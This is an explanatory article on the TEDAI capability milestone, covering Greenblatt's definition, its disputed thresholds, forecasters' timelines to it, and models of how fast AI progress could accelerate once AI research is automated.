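# Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI) as a milestone in takeoff and risk arguments

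## What TEDAI means and why it was defined

Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI) is a proposed milestone in AI development. It means AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task a person could do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the term in a December 2024 forum post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He wanted a name for the point where human cognitive labour becomes obsolete. Other writers use "TED-AI" or "Top-Expert-Dominating AI".

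Such a milestone is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but two people can give the same date for AGI and expect quite different systems to exist on that date. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts what he calls "Minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In an interview he put the odds of reaching it by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and in the same interview he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Someone who hears only "AGI by 2028" could therefore be wrong by years about when AI will match the best scientists.

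Legg's colleagues use "AGI" on its own to mean something more demanding. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute, which Legg helps direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In September 2026, Legg said it was premature to declare AGI achieved. That same month Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out, so it is hard to tell whether Huang and Legg disagree about the model or only about what "AGI" means.

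Some of the confusion about AGI comes from treating performance and range as a single scale. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Anyone who cares only about range can say that AGI arrived years ago, whereas TEDAI sets a high bar for both range and performance.

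In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argued that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing how it is defined can easily double or triple the median forecast.

### The definition, clause by clause

Greenblatt defined TEDAI as AIs that "strictly dominate top human experts" in virtually all cognitive tasks, with limits on speed and cost. Strict dominance rules out averaging across tasks, so outclassing every living physicist and programmer would not make up for reading engineering drawings worse than a good draughtsman. "Virtually" allows some exceptions, though Greenblatt did not specify how many.

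TEDAI is defined by comparison with the top experts in each field, unlike Minimal AGI. It also differs from OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition while people were still better at a large share of the work. Cotra quoted it in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 because the policy writer Dean Ball had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, met it. She and others disagreed.

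Greenblatt used "cognitive tasks" to mean tasks a person could do remotely. The definition excludes physical work on site, so a TEDAI need not be able to fit a pipe or carry out a laboratory experiment. It would still have to beat the best experts at designing the plumbing or planning the experiment.

The speed clause measures the time taken to finish the work, so generating text a hundred times faster than a person is not enough if the AI needs too many attempts to get a usable answer. The AI can cost up to five times as much as the human, although the first version of the post required it to be 2x cheaper. For example, if a specialist in contract law spent 40 hours on an opinion and charged $8,000, a TEDAI would have to produce a better opinion in at most 20 hours and for at most $40,000. At those limits it would cost ten times as much per hour as the lawyer, so a system can qualify while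 it is still much more expensive than a human expert.

A footnote adds that the human experts in the comparison may use only AI that was available by January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT but before that of GPT-4. Without some such cut-off, the test would not work, because future experts would have access to future AI. For example, as Cotra noted, a person paired with a chess program can draw against another program by deferring to their partner on every move, but such a match compares the program with itself. Greenblatt gave this problem as the main reason for the cut-off. He added that a comparison with people whom AI had substantially augmented could also mislead, because the standard would keep rising as AI improved.

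### Four levels of capability

TEDAI was the third of four levels in the post. Greenblatt defined the lower two by labour acceleration, which is how many times faster an AI company's staff would have to work, without any AI newer than January 2023, to match the benefit they get from AI. A "3x AI" helps the company make more powerful AI as much as having all its employees work three times faster would. The measure assumes that the company can spend as much on running the AIs as it does on salaries, and that it has a reasonable time, say six months, to fit them into its work. It covers AI research, meaning the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable, but not work on hardware.

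Greenblatt also tried to describe what working with each level of AI would be like, assuming AI methods did not change radically in the meantime. He expected a 3x AI to feel about as smart as a weak junior engineer, one in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires. It would know far more than that engineer, work faster, give up less easily and be better at sorting out software problems, but it would also seem really dumb in certain ways and sometimes do very stupid things. Part of its value would come from working closely with engineers, and part from doing longer jobs alone and asking for help when it got stuck.

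A 10x AI would feel like a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. It would keep AI's advantages in knowledge, speed and persistence but remain somewhat less robust than a person. TEDAI would feel roughly as smart as a top human expert, and those advantages would make it better than the experts in virtually all domains, so human help would no longer matter. The top level, "very generally superhuman AIs", is close to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Greenblatt said only that everything at this level is really hard to predict.

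He did not expect AI to pass all four levels at once, and guessed that 3x AIs would come more than a year before very generally superhuman AIs. This is a claim about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

Greenblatt measured the lower levels by their effect on AI research because he was ultimately worried about AI that greatly accelerates research and development. He argued that AI research comes first because speeding it up could quickly bring much stronger AI. He counted only the effect on labour, not the overall speed of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. People who agree about what an AI can do may still disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow progress, and that disagreement is a distraction when discussing whether a safety measure would work on that AI.

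A commenter on the post pointed out a weakness in the measure. Earlier models help a good deal in training companies' reasoning models, by generating data and grading answers. If no increase in the staff's speed could replace that help, an unremarkable older model might already count as a 2x AI. Greenblatt replied that he meant work that employees do or would typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The commenter answered that a model might be mediocre at the staff's usual work but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs that it set off very rapid progress. Such a model would score low under the narrower definition. Both thought this unlikely in the short term, but the measure still depends on assumptions about what researchers do, which AI itself may change.

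Labour acceleration works even less well as a measure at TEDAI. Greenblatt guessed that it would be above 30x, but called the figure very unclear because it would depend on the AIs' cost and speed and on how well research can be split into parallel pieces. More fundamentally, labour acceleration is a multiple of the speed of the company's employees, which no longer describes how the work is done once they have nothing to add. The third level therefore needed a definition based on what the AI can do compared with people.

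### The yardsticks Greenblatt turned down

Greenblatt wrote that some people define "AGI" to mean the same as TEDAI, but that a separate, precise term is clearer. He discussed three alternatives at greater length.

One was the length of task an AI can do. In AI researcher Richard Ngo's "t-AGI" framework, as summarised by AISafety.info, a "1-second AGI" can do most things that take a person one second, and a "1-month AGI" can do month-long work such as developing a new app. Greenblatt was not confident that task length would be the key variable. He also had no good sense of what the levels would feel like, which one AI had reached, or how to measure it even in principle.

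The first of these doubts has held up well. The research group METR publishes a widely used measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that this length was about 20 times greater for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than for METR's own set of tasks. He had expected a factor of about four, and he thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. For tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the length was two or three times shorter than on METR's set. A model whose task length varies this much between kinds of work does not sit at any one level of t-AGI. Task length can still help predict when a milestone will be reached, even if it is not a good definition of the milestone. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines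 Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding.

Another candidate was Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), which ties a model's capability to the precautions the company must take. When Greenblatt wrote, Anthropic had not defined the levels above ASL-3, and he had seen conversations go wrong because people made different guesses about what the higher levels would mean. A scale built around precautions can also shift when the company revises them. In May 2025, Greenblatt complained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that Anthropic had loosened ASL-3's security requirements about a week before announcing that it had met them. Anthropic called the change minor.

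That left purely qualitative labels, such as "as smart as a junior engineer". Greenblatt used them but did not want to rely on them, because he expected people to disagree radically about how smart a given system is. Such disagreement soon appeared under the post, where a commenter suggested that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, already felt as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google. By that measure, o3 would be above the 3x level.

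Even so, Greenblatt gave rough conversions into two of the scales he had rejected, with question marks after the shorter task lengths.

| Level | Length of task | Anthropic safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AIs | 4 hours | late ASL-3 or early ASL-4 |
| 10x AIs | 2 days | late ASL-4 or early ASL-5 |
| TEDAI | more than 1 year | ASL-5 or higher |
| Very generally superhuman AIs | no estimate | no estimate |

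### The missing level: full automation of AI research

That table has a wide gap between its second and third rows. In a later comment under the post, Greenblatt wished he had filled it with AI capable of full automation of AI research, the point where removing all human researchers would barely slow AI progress. Thresholds for "barely" vary. Cotra's was a slowdown of less than 25% if the leading company fired its whole technical staff, a figure she called pretty arbitrary. Greenblatt has used about 5%.

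Two weaker milestones, parity and the Automated Coder, come up in the same discussions. Parity is Cotra's term for the point where a field would lose more by giving up its AIs than by giving up its humans. People may still be better at important parts of the work at that point, and firing them would still hurt the field. The AI Futures Project uses a similar test to define the Automated Coder, which is AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. An Automated Coder could still lack research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. In spring 2026, Greenblatt judged that AIs had quite bad taste in many domains, and that their taste was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

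Full automation of AI research probably comes before TEDAI. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything also beats them at AI research, so it could take over the research if cost were no object, though a TEDAI may cost five times as much as the expert it replaces. But AI that can run AI research may still be worse than people at plenty of other things. To reach TEDAI, developers would have to fix every deficiency relative to the human range of abilities, including ones that hardly matter for writing and testing machine learning code, such as Greenblatt's example of vision.

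AI companies also have strong reasons to improve their AIs' research skills first. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt said that the companies are trying really hard to make their AIs good at AI research, and that this work suits current training methods because results are fairly easy to check and progress is visible along the way. Patel, the host, described the more general milestone as AI that could be dropped into any job. It could join the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and learn to improve its manufacturing process, or enter Texas politics in the 1940s and outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson. Greenblatt expected that milestone to come later than full automation of AI research. He thought AI would be able to do the work of Patel's video editors at around the time AI research is fully automated, depending on how much effort the companies put into getting AI to understand video.

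## Disputes over where the bar should stand

Readers of Greenblatt's post soon found cases where the definition of TEDAI gave odd results. He has since adjusted it, and other forecasters have set their own bars.

### Experience that only insiders have

One commenter pointed to engineers deep in the supply chain for AI chips, whose detailed knowledge of their particular operation an AI would lack by default. The commenter expected an important stretch of takeoff in which AIs could take over such a job only after perhaps a month of learning from the people who do it. By then, companies would have made AIs dominant at the most important tasks, but many other tasks would not have been worth the effort. Under the original wording, TEDAI could arrive long after AIs dominated at everything important.

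The commenter compared this with the researcher Tom Davidson's model of takeoff speeds, which counts a task once AI could "readily" automate it. As the commenter recalled the test, it must be profitable for organisations to make the changes AI needs to do the task, and they must be able to finish those changes within a year if they prioritise them. The commenter thought a year was too long when milestones may be only months apart. The commenter also doubted the profit condition, because AI labour might be so valuable elsewhere that companies would sensibly leave people in some of their old jobs.

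Greenblatt agreed that his definition had left this open. He now means that an employer would strictly prefer the AI to any human expert in important fields such as mechanical engineering or drone research, setting aside narrow, job-specific experience. He said this was closer to Davidson's idea.

How much this exemption matters depends on how quickly AIs learn on the job. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said that an AI given a large, unfamiliar code base can learn as much in an hour as a person might in a few weeks, but that its understanding then levels off below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. He said models from a year or two earlier might have matched only a day of human study. Patel doubted that quick learning would be enough in other fields, arguing that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt replied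 that most fields are fairly shallow, and that a good generalist with time to practise and talk to people would do a pretty good job.

If Greenblatt is right, the exemption covers only a short period of training. But if AIs keep levelling off below long-time employees, it covers a lasting weakness, and an employer would have good reason to keep those employees.

### When the human is cheaper

Greenblatt explained in a footnote to *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* that he had dropped the requirement for the AI to be 2x cheaper because it depended on prices that AI itself would change. Suppose an AI can draft a contract for $1,000 and a lawyer charges $8,000. Employers switch to the AI, which raises the price of computing power, and lawyers short of work lower their fees, until employers hardly care which they hire. The AI is then no longer 2x cheaper,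 even though it drafts contracts just as well as before. Greenblatt acknowledged that wages may be slow to fall and that the argument does not cover work where the employer needs to trust whoever does it.

A commenter objected to the new limit of five times the human's cost, arguing that people who can do a task for a fifth of the cost are not obsolete at it. Some employers would pay more for a TEDAI to do the task better and in half the time, but others would be happy with slower, cheaper work that was good enough.

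Greenblatt also suggested in the footnote that the 2x rule could instead be calculated with the wages and computing prices that earlier trends would have led to. The commenter thought this could set the bar too low, because companies spend far less on computing power than on human cognitive work. If they spent $1 on computing for every $50 on salaries, an AI that did $2 of work per dollar of computing at every task could take over only about $2 of that $50. Unless more computing power became available, most of the income would still go to people.

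AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, an annotated talk on the future of jobs, argues that no milestone that companies reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could be true even if a company built a TEDAI tomorrow, because the definition covers only what the AI can do and at what price, and employers might take years to adopt it. The word "obsolete" is therefore best read as a claim about who would do the work better.

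### Far ahead in most fields, barely ahead in a few

The commenter who raised the cost problem also partly answered it. AI will not be equally good at everything, so if it costs five times as much as a person only at its worst task, it is surely far superhuman at most others, and people are obsolete at those.

That makes Greenblatt's description of TEDAI as "roughly as smart as a top human expert" seem like an understatement. The commenter expected such an AI to seem much smarter than the experts in more than half of fields, with surprising weaknesses in a few. It would probably seem clever before it did the work well, because seeming clever is easier to train. The commenter wondered whether Greenblatt meant a single copy of the AI and expected most of its advantage to come from running many copies together.

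Greenblatt has since described AIs with fairly uneven skills himself, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He imagined that the AIs that automate AI research would be incredibly superhuman at work with very short feedback loops, such as writing the low-level programs that run on AI chips, and would be able to match people at the rest of research and development. He did not expect them to be narrow savants. But if the weakest skills take much longer to improve than the others, AI could be close to superintelligence in most fields by the time it qualifies as TEDAI.

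Setting aside job-specific experience makes this less likely because it excludes some of the tasks where AI would do worst, but general weaknesses such as poor vision remain.

### How much "virtually all" leaves out

The AI Futures Project sets a lower bar than Greenblatt does. Under its definition, a TEDAI need only be "at least as good as" the leading people in each field, across virtually all cognitive tasks, so an AI that only matches them can qualify. The group used this definition for "AGI" in its spring 2026 forecasts. A reader replied that the definition was useless without a stated meaning for "virtually", and compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light. Reaching 99% of light speed takes about 50% more energy than reaching 98%, and reaching 99.9% takes more than five times as much as reaching 98%. If the last few tasks are similarly hard for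 AI, two people who interpret "virtually" slightly differently could make TEDAI forecasts that differ by years.

The AI Futures Project had given a figure a few months earlier, in a footnote to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress. To qualify, an AI dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

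This test avoids some of the problems with Greenblatt's wording. Three months should be enough to learn what the chip engineer knows, if the commenter's guess of one month is about right. A limit on computing power also does not change when wages fall. But the jobs in the remaining 5% could be the ones that matter most, and the footnote sets no standard for how well the AI must do the other 95%. The group's test for superintelligence does specify how far above the best human the AI must be.

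Greenblatt worried that the test was a bit weaker than the group intended. In a footnote to his 2026 post for Redwood Research, he added the condition that, in any reasonably important field of research and development, an employer would certainly prefer the AI to the top human expert, physical work aside. Another reader asked the AI Futures Project whether its TEDAI could design a complex machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer. Under the 95% test, mechanical engineering could be among the exceptions, but Greenblatt's condition rules that out.

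The 95% test is useful in a forecasting model, which requires a definite threshold, although the group says its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. Greenblatt's version is better for arguments that depend on the best human experts being unable to improve on the AI's work. Those arguments would fail if a few of these experts could still find a flaw that the AI had missed, even if nearly every office job were automated.

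### What a field would lose without its people

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asked what would happen to a field's output if all the humans in it stopped work, rather than comparing AI with people task by task. Throughout history, output would have fallen to zero. Farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without machines, but the machines would produce nothing without farmers. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because production depends on both.

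She calls the first threshold "adequacy", when the machines could keep producing something, however badly, if the people left. The second is "parity", when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. The last is "supremacy", when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a computer playing alone now wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner.

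Each of these is useful for a different question. Adequacy matters for whether AIs could carry on without us at all. Parity is more informative about the pace of progress, since Cotra expects AI research at that point to have the equivalent of millions of researchers, up from thousands now. Supremacy is closer than TEDAI to the ordinary meaning of "obsolete", because it includes the cost of employing people and the trouble of working with them. If people could still do a worthwhile task for a fifth of what AIs cost, the field could get less for its money by removing them.

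Cotra also applies her bars to AI production, which includes chip factories, the equipment inside them and power plants. TEDAI leaves out physical work, so an AI could qualify and still need people to build and repair the machines it runs on.

The drawback of adequacy as a milestone is that AIs could reach it without anyone noticing, because no company would test for it by handing its research to AIs that could barely do it. Cotra thought in 2026 that AIs had probably not reached adequacy in AI research, and that AI agents left to themselves would get catastrophically stuck within weeks. But she would not have been totally shocked to learn that they had already passed the milestone.

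A reader made a similar complaint about the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. A company that gave up either its AIs or its software engineers would presumably go out of business, so its choice could not show which mattered more. The group acknowledged the weakness but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested watching for the point where spending on AI approaches spending on engineers' salaries. This can be measured, but falling AI prices would make AI look less important even as it did more of the work.

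Greenblatt's Redwood Research post makes parity a little more definite by comparing losing the people with going back to the AI of 2020. The date specifies what "giving up AI" means, as his January 2023 cut-off does for TEDAI, but the comparison still requires judgement.

### Does the AI of December 2026 qualify?

AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, as many people would expect of a system that had overtaken the experts. These results changed the mind of Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting and works with an AI forecasting company. In 2025 he thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights near the frontier of knowledge. He wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by August of that year their solutions to important open problems had clearly shown they could produce such insights.

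But proving theorems is only part of mathematics. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that same month, Patel said he had not seen AI produce very impressive new theory, such as the idea of topology. Greenblatt thought it had managed "baby's first new theory" and that AIs were still moving along a continuum from there to founding a field like group theory. Both spoke four months ago, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

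Forecasting gives a more direct comparison, because people and AIs answer the same questions and are scored against what happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

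The best individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Other results are more favorable to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records and also found them about level. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots.

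AI does not yet meet Greenblatt's standard in forecasting, because that standard requires strict dominance and AI has only tied. It may meet the AI Futures Project's standard, which accepts a tie, though the four professionals at the top of Wilson's table are a reason for doubt. Forecasting alone cannot settle whether today's AI is a TEDAI under either definition, because "virtually all" allows exceptions and forecasting could be one.

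AI research is harder to treat as an exception, because Greenblatt requires AI to outperform top human experts in every reasonably important field of research and development. In August he said that AIs could match mediocre machine learning researchers, but that mediocre researchers are not much help. Unless AI has overtaken the best researchers since then, it falls short of TEDAI in the field where companies are trying hardest to improve it.

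## When TEDAI might arrive and how fast takeoff would be

Few forecasters give dates for TEDAI by name. The main ones who do are Greenblatt and two members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The table lists their median dates, by which each thinks there is a 50% chance that TEDAI will have arrived.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Earlier milestone | TEDAI |
|---|---|---|---|
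| Kokotajlo | Summer 2026 | Full automation of AI research: end of 2028 | November 2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | Full automation of AI research: 2030 or 2031 | About 2033 (similar milestone) |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI research: early 2031 | About 2034 |

Greenblatt's 2034 date for TEDAI follows from his spring post for Redwood Research, where he put his medians for parity in AI research and for TEDAI around 3.5 years apart. He called his views unstable and had moved his dates later in the previous week. The 2033 date, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, is for AI that "beats all humans on the job". That is close to TEDAI, but he did not call it that, so the difference between the dates does not show that he changed his mind.

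Kokotajlo's date comes from a reader who, commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update, quoted his median for TEDAI as November 2028, with a 23% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. The reader asked why his median for AI that matches the best AI researchers was a month later, when a TEDAI should already be able to do their work. A one-month gap is too small to matter in estimates this rough, but Kokotajlo seems to expect the two milestones very close together. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him also gives the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research.

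Lifland's median for TEDAI was January 2035 at the start of the year. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's medians about 1.5 years earlier, which puts his at around mid-2033. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, who gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

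These dates are not strictly comparable. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Greenblatt allows for ordinary regulation, but mostly not for aggressive attempts to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project also counts AI that only ties with top experts as TEDAI, which should make its dates somewhat earlier than they would be under Greenblatt's definition.

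The forecasters have repeatedly revised their estimates, which is a reason not to rely on any one year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past medians for AGI, which the group now equates with TEDAI. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2027 at the end of 2022, and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025, and later moved to 2035. When the group rebuilt its forecasting model in late 2025, its views on coding automation changed more because of the new modeling than because of new evidence about AI.

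Cotra gave TEDAI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. With under four weeks left, that looks unlikely, but some of her other predictions for the year were too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that by early March her January forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete clearly looked too low.

### Why the wait is shorter than the gap between dates

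The median dates for parity and TEDAI in Greenblatt's spring forecast are 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.75 years. The figures are compatible because the gap between two median dates is usually longer than the median time between the events.

Suppose the first milestone will take 2, 5 or 20 years, and the second will follow 1, 2 or 10 years after that. Suppose also that the three lengths for each stage are equally likely, and that the length of the first stage has no effect on the second. The nine possible totals are 3, 4, 6, 7, 12, 15, 21, 22 and 30 years, so the median date for the second milestone is year 12. That is seven years after the median date for the first milestone, year 5, even though the median wait between the two milestones is only two years.

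The extra five years arise because each stage has a one in three chance of a long delay (20 years for the first, 10 for the second). Five of the nine combinations include at least one long delay, so the median total includes one even though the median for each stage does not.

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.75 years also assumes that parity arrives before 2035. He thinks early arrival and fast takeoff go together, so he would expect a shorter wait if parity came in mid-2028. Lifland gave a similar example in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded before the April update. His median dates for the Automated Coder and TEDAI were then three years apart, but his median estimate of the wait between them was about 1.25 years. The time available to prepare between automated research and TEDAI would probably be about half the gap between the published median dates, or less.

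### From faster staff to faster progress

To estimate takeoff speed, forecasters need to work out how much AI progress speeds up when labour does. In 2024 Greenblatt assumed that two fifths of progress came from software, which would speed up in step with labour, while the other three fifths would continue at the old pace. If staff effectively worked three times as fast, progress would be 2/5 × 3 + 3/5 = 1.8 times as fast. A 25% penalty for limited computing power reduced that to about 1.6.

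He replaced this in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and called his earlier modelling out of date. The new calculation starts from the idea that if staff speed and computing power for experiments both rose by the same factor, research would speed up by that factor. He guessed that labour accounts for slightly more of the effect than computing power:

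research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays the same, only the labour term matters, so doubling labour makes research about 1.46 times as fast. Greenblatt attributed about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to bigger training runs, which gives:

AI progress = 2/3 × labour^0.55 + 1/3

| Labour acceleration | 2024 formula, no penalty | 2026 formula |
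|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.8x | 1.6x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 2.7x |
| 30x | 12.6x | 4.7x |

At 3x, the new formula gives about the same answer as the old one after its penalty. At higher levels they differ a lot, because extra labour adds less and less when computing power doesn't grow with it. Greenblatt intended the new formula for increases below 30x, so the last row is at the edge of its range. He also thought the exponent on labour could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, which would give between 2.2x and 7.5x at 30x.

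An older estimate is that TEDAI would speed up progress by 15x. Under the 2024 formula, that requires a labour acceleration of 36x, in line with Greenblatt's guess at the time that TEDAI would accelerate labour by more than 30x. The 2026 formula would require about 275x, far outside the range he meant that formula for, so the 15x estimate now has little support.

Estimates of today's speed-up vary widely too. Anthropic reported that a staff survey found a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview. Greenblatt doubted that this meant a labour acceleration of 4x. He guessed about 1.55x, which by his formula makes progress roughly 1.2 times as fast. If he accepted the 4x figure, he would cut his median estimate of the time until the Automated Coder from 4 years to about 1.3.

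Greenblatt also disagreed with Anthropic about how large a productivity gain would double the overall pace. The company estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it was seeing, which is 40x if the survey is taken literally. Greenblatt's formula gives a doubling at about 5.3x, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x.

### How the AI Futures Model gets to TEDAI

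The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress divides the path to TEDAI into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, and the second ends with AI that matches the best human researcher's research taste. The third covers what happens once AI research no longer needs people, including the arrival of TEDAI and superintelligence. Superintelligence requires a lead over the best humans that is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

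The group originally dated the first stage by extrapolating METR's measure of task length. In August 2026 it added methods based on AI company revenue and on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It now prefers the uplift method. In the simplest version, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20x. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the resulting date is May 2028.

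This method is not very sensitive to the disputed productivity surveys. If current uplift were only 1.5x, the Automated Coder would arrive just five months later, while a doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it by 21 months. The full model is more complicated, partly because it lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more of the coding. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates, but they share much of the same model, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate forecasts would be.

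After coding is automated, the shortage of computing power for experiments matters more, and further gains in coding help less and less. Better research taste then becomes the main way to speed up AI research, because a lab that picks better experiments gets more from the same chips. But each advance makes the next one harder to find, so the speed of takeoff depends largely on whether the gains from better research taste outweigh this growing difficulty.

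Suppose each doubling of AI capability requires three times as much research effort as the last. If better research taste makes every experiment four times as productive over the same period, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so successive doublings might take 12 months, then 9, then about 7. If taste only makes experiments twice as productive, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and the explosion ends unless more computing power is added. The group's simulations include both kinds of outcome, and in some, AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in months.

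Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about takeoff mainly because they expect taste to improve at different rates. The model has a parameter for this, with higher values meaning faster improvement. In the August update, Kokotajlo set it at 3 and Halstead at 2.69, while Lifland raised his value from 2.1 to 2.3. Lifland had said on AXRP that it was the most important parameter for a fast intelligence explosion and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly.

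Halstead has since reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. This is a marked change from Greenblatt's judgement in the spring that AIs' taste was quite bad in many domains. But P-Zero's tasks have checkable answers, and taste may matter most where answers can't be checked quickly. The result is better evidence that AI can choose among small experiments than that it can decide how to use a year's computing budget.

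In August, the group also adjusted the model to include the time it takes to train a new AI after finding a better method, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. But the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead thought that including these would make it quite unlikely that getting from the Automated Coder to TEDAI would take more than five years.

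Lifland makes the same kind of correction by hand. In December 2025, the model with his settings gave a 43% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years, and he raised this to 60%. He gave a 30% chance that it would take less than a year. On AXRP, his median for the same step was two years, but he gave about a one in five chance that it would take ten years or more.

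### Four or five years of progress in one

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt argued that once AIs roughly match the best human AI researchers, they could make four or five years of progress, at today's pace, in one year. That is close to the 4.7x his formula gives for a labour acceleration of 30x. However, the formula leaves out continued improvement in the AIs and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, both of which matter over a whole year.

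Progress like this could not come mainly from bigger training runs, because companies could not add five years' worth of chips in one year. Greenblatt estimated that making up the shortfall would take about eight years' worth of progress in algorithms. He thought Anthropic's Mythos had used a little over a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. With today's methods, he said, GPT-3's computing power could train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Six years of better methods have therefore produced a little over three years of overall progress. That ratio suggests that five years of overall progress would take more like nine or ten years' worth of better methods, though he meant all of these numbers as rough.

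Patel asked why AI had not advanced faster already if clever research was so powerful. Many researchers had tried to make models reason in 2022, but they succeeded only once far more computing power was available. Greenblatt answered that abundant computing power makes up for bugs and badly chosen settings. He thought researchers with better intuition could have got interesting mathematical results even from GPT-3. If so, a large supply of excellent AI researchers would partly make up for a shortage of chips. But Greenblatt's claim is a judgement about what people could have done, and the history fits Patel's view about equally well.

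Patel also doubted that automated researchers could replace the industry that turns experts' judgement into training material. He attributed much of AI's recent improvement to this industry, which is worth tens of billions of dollars. Greenblatt thought the last two doublings of spending on expert data had made little difference. He believed training exercises had improved mainly because companies had learned which ones to build and had used AI to build them.

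Greenblatt added that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Patel is right that an input can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending. But Greenblatt's argument allows for AI needing expert data, as long as it can make progress without companies buying much more of it.

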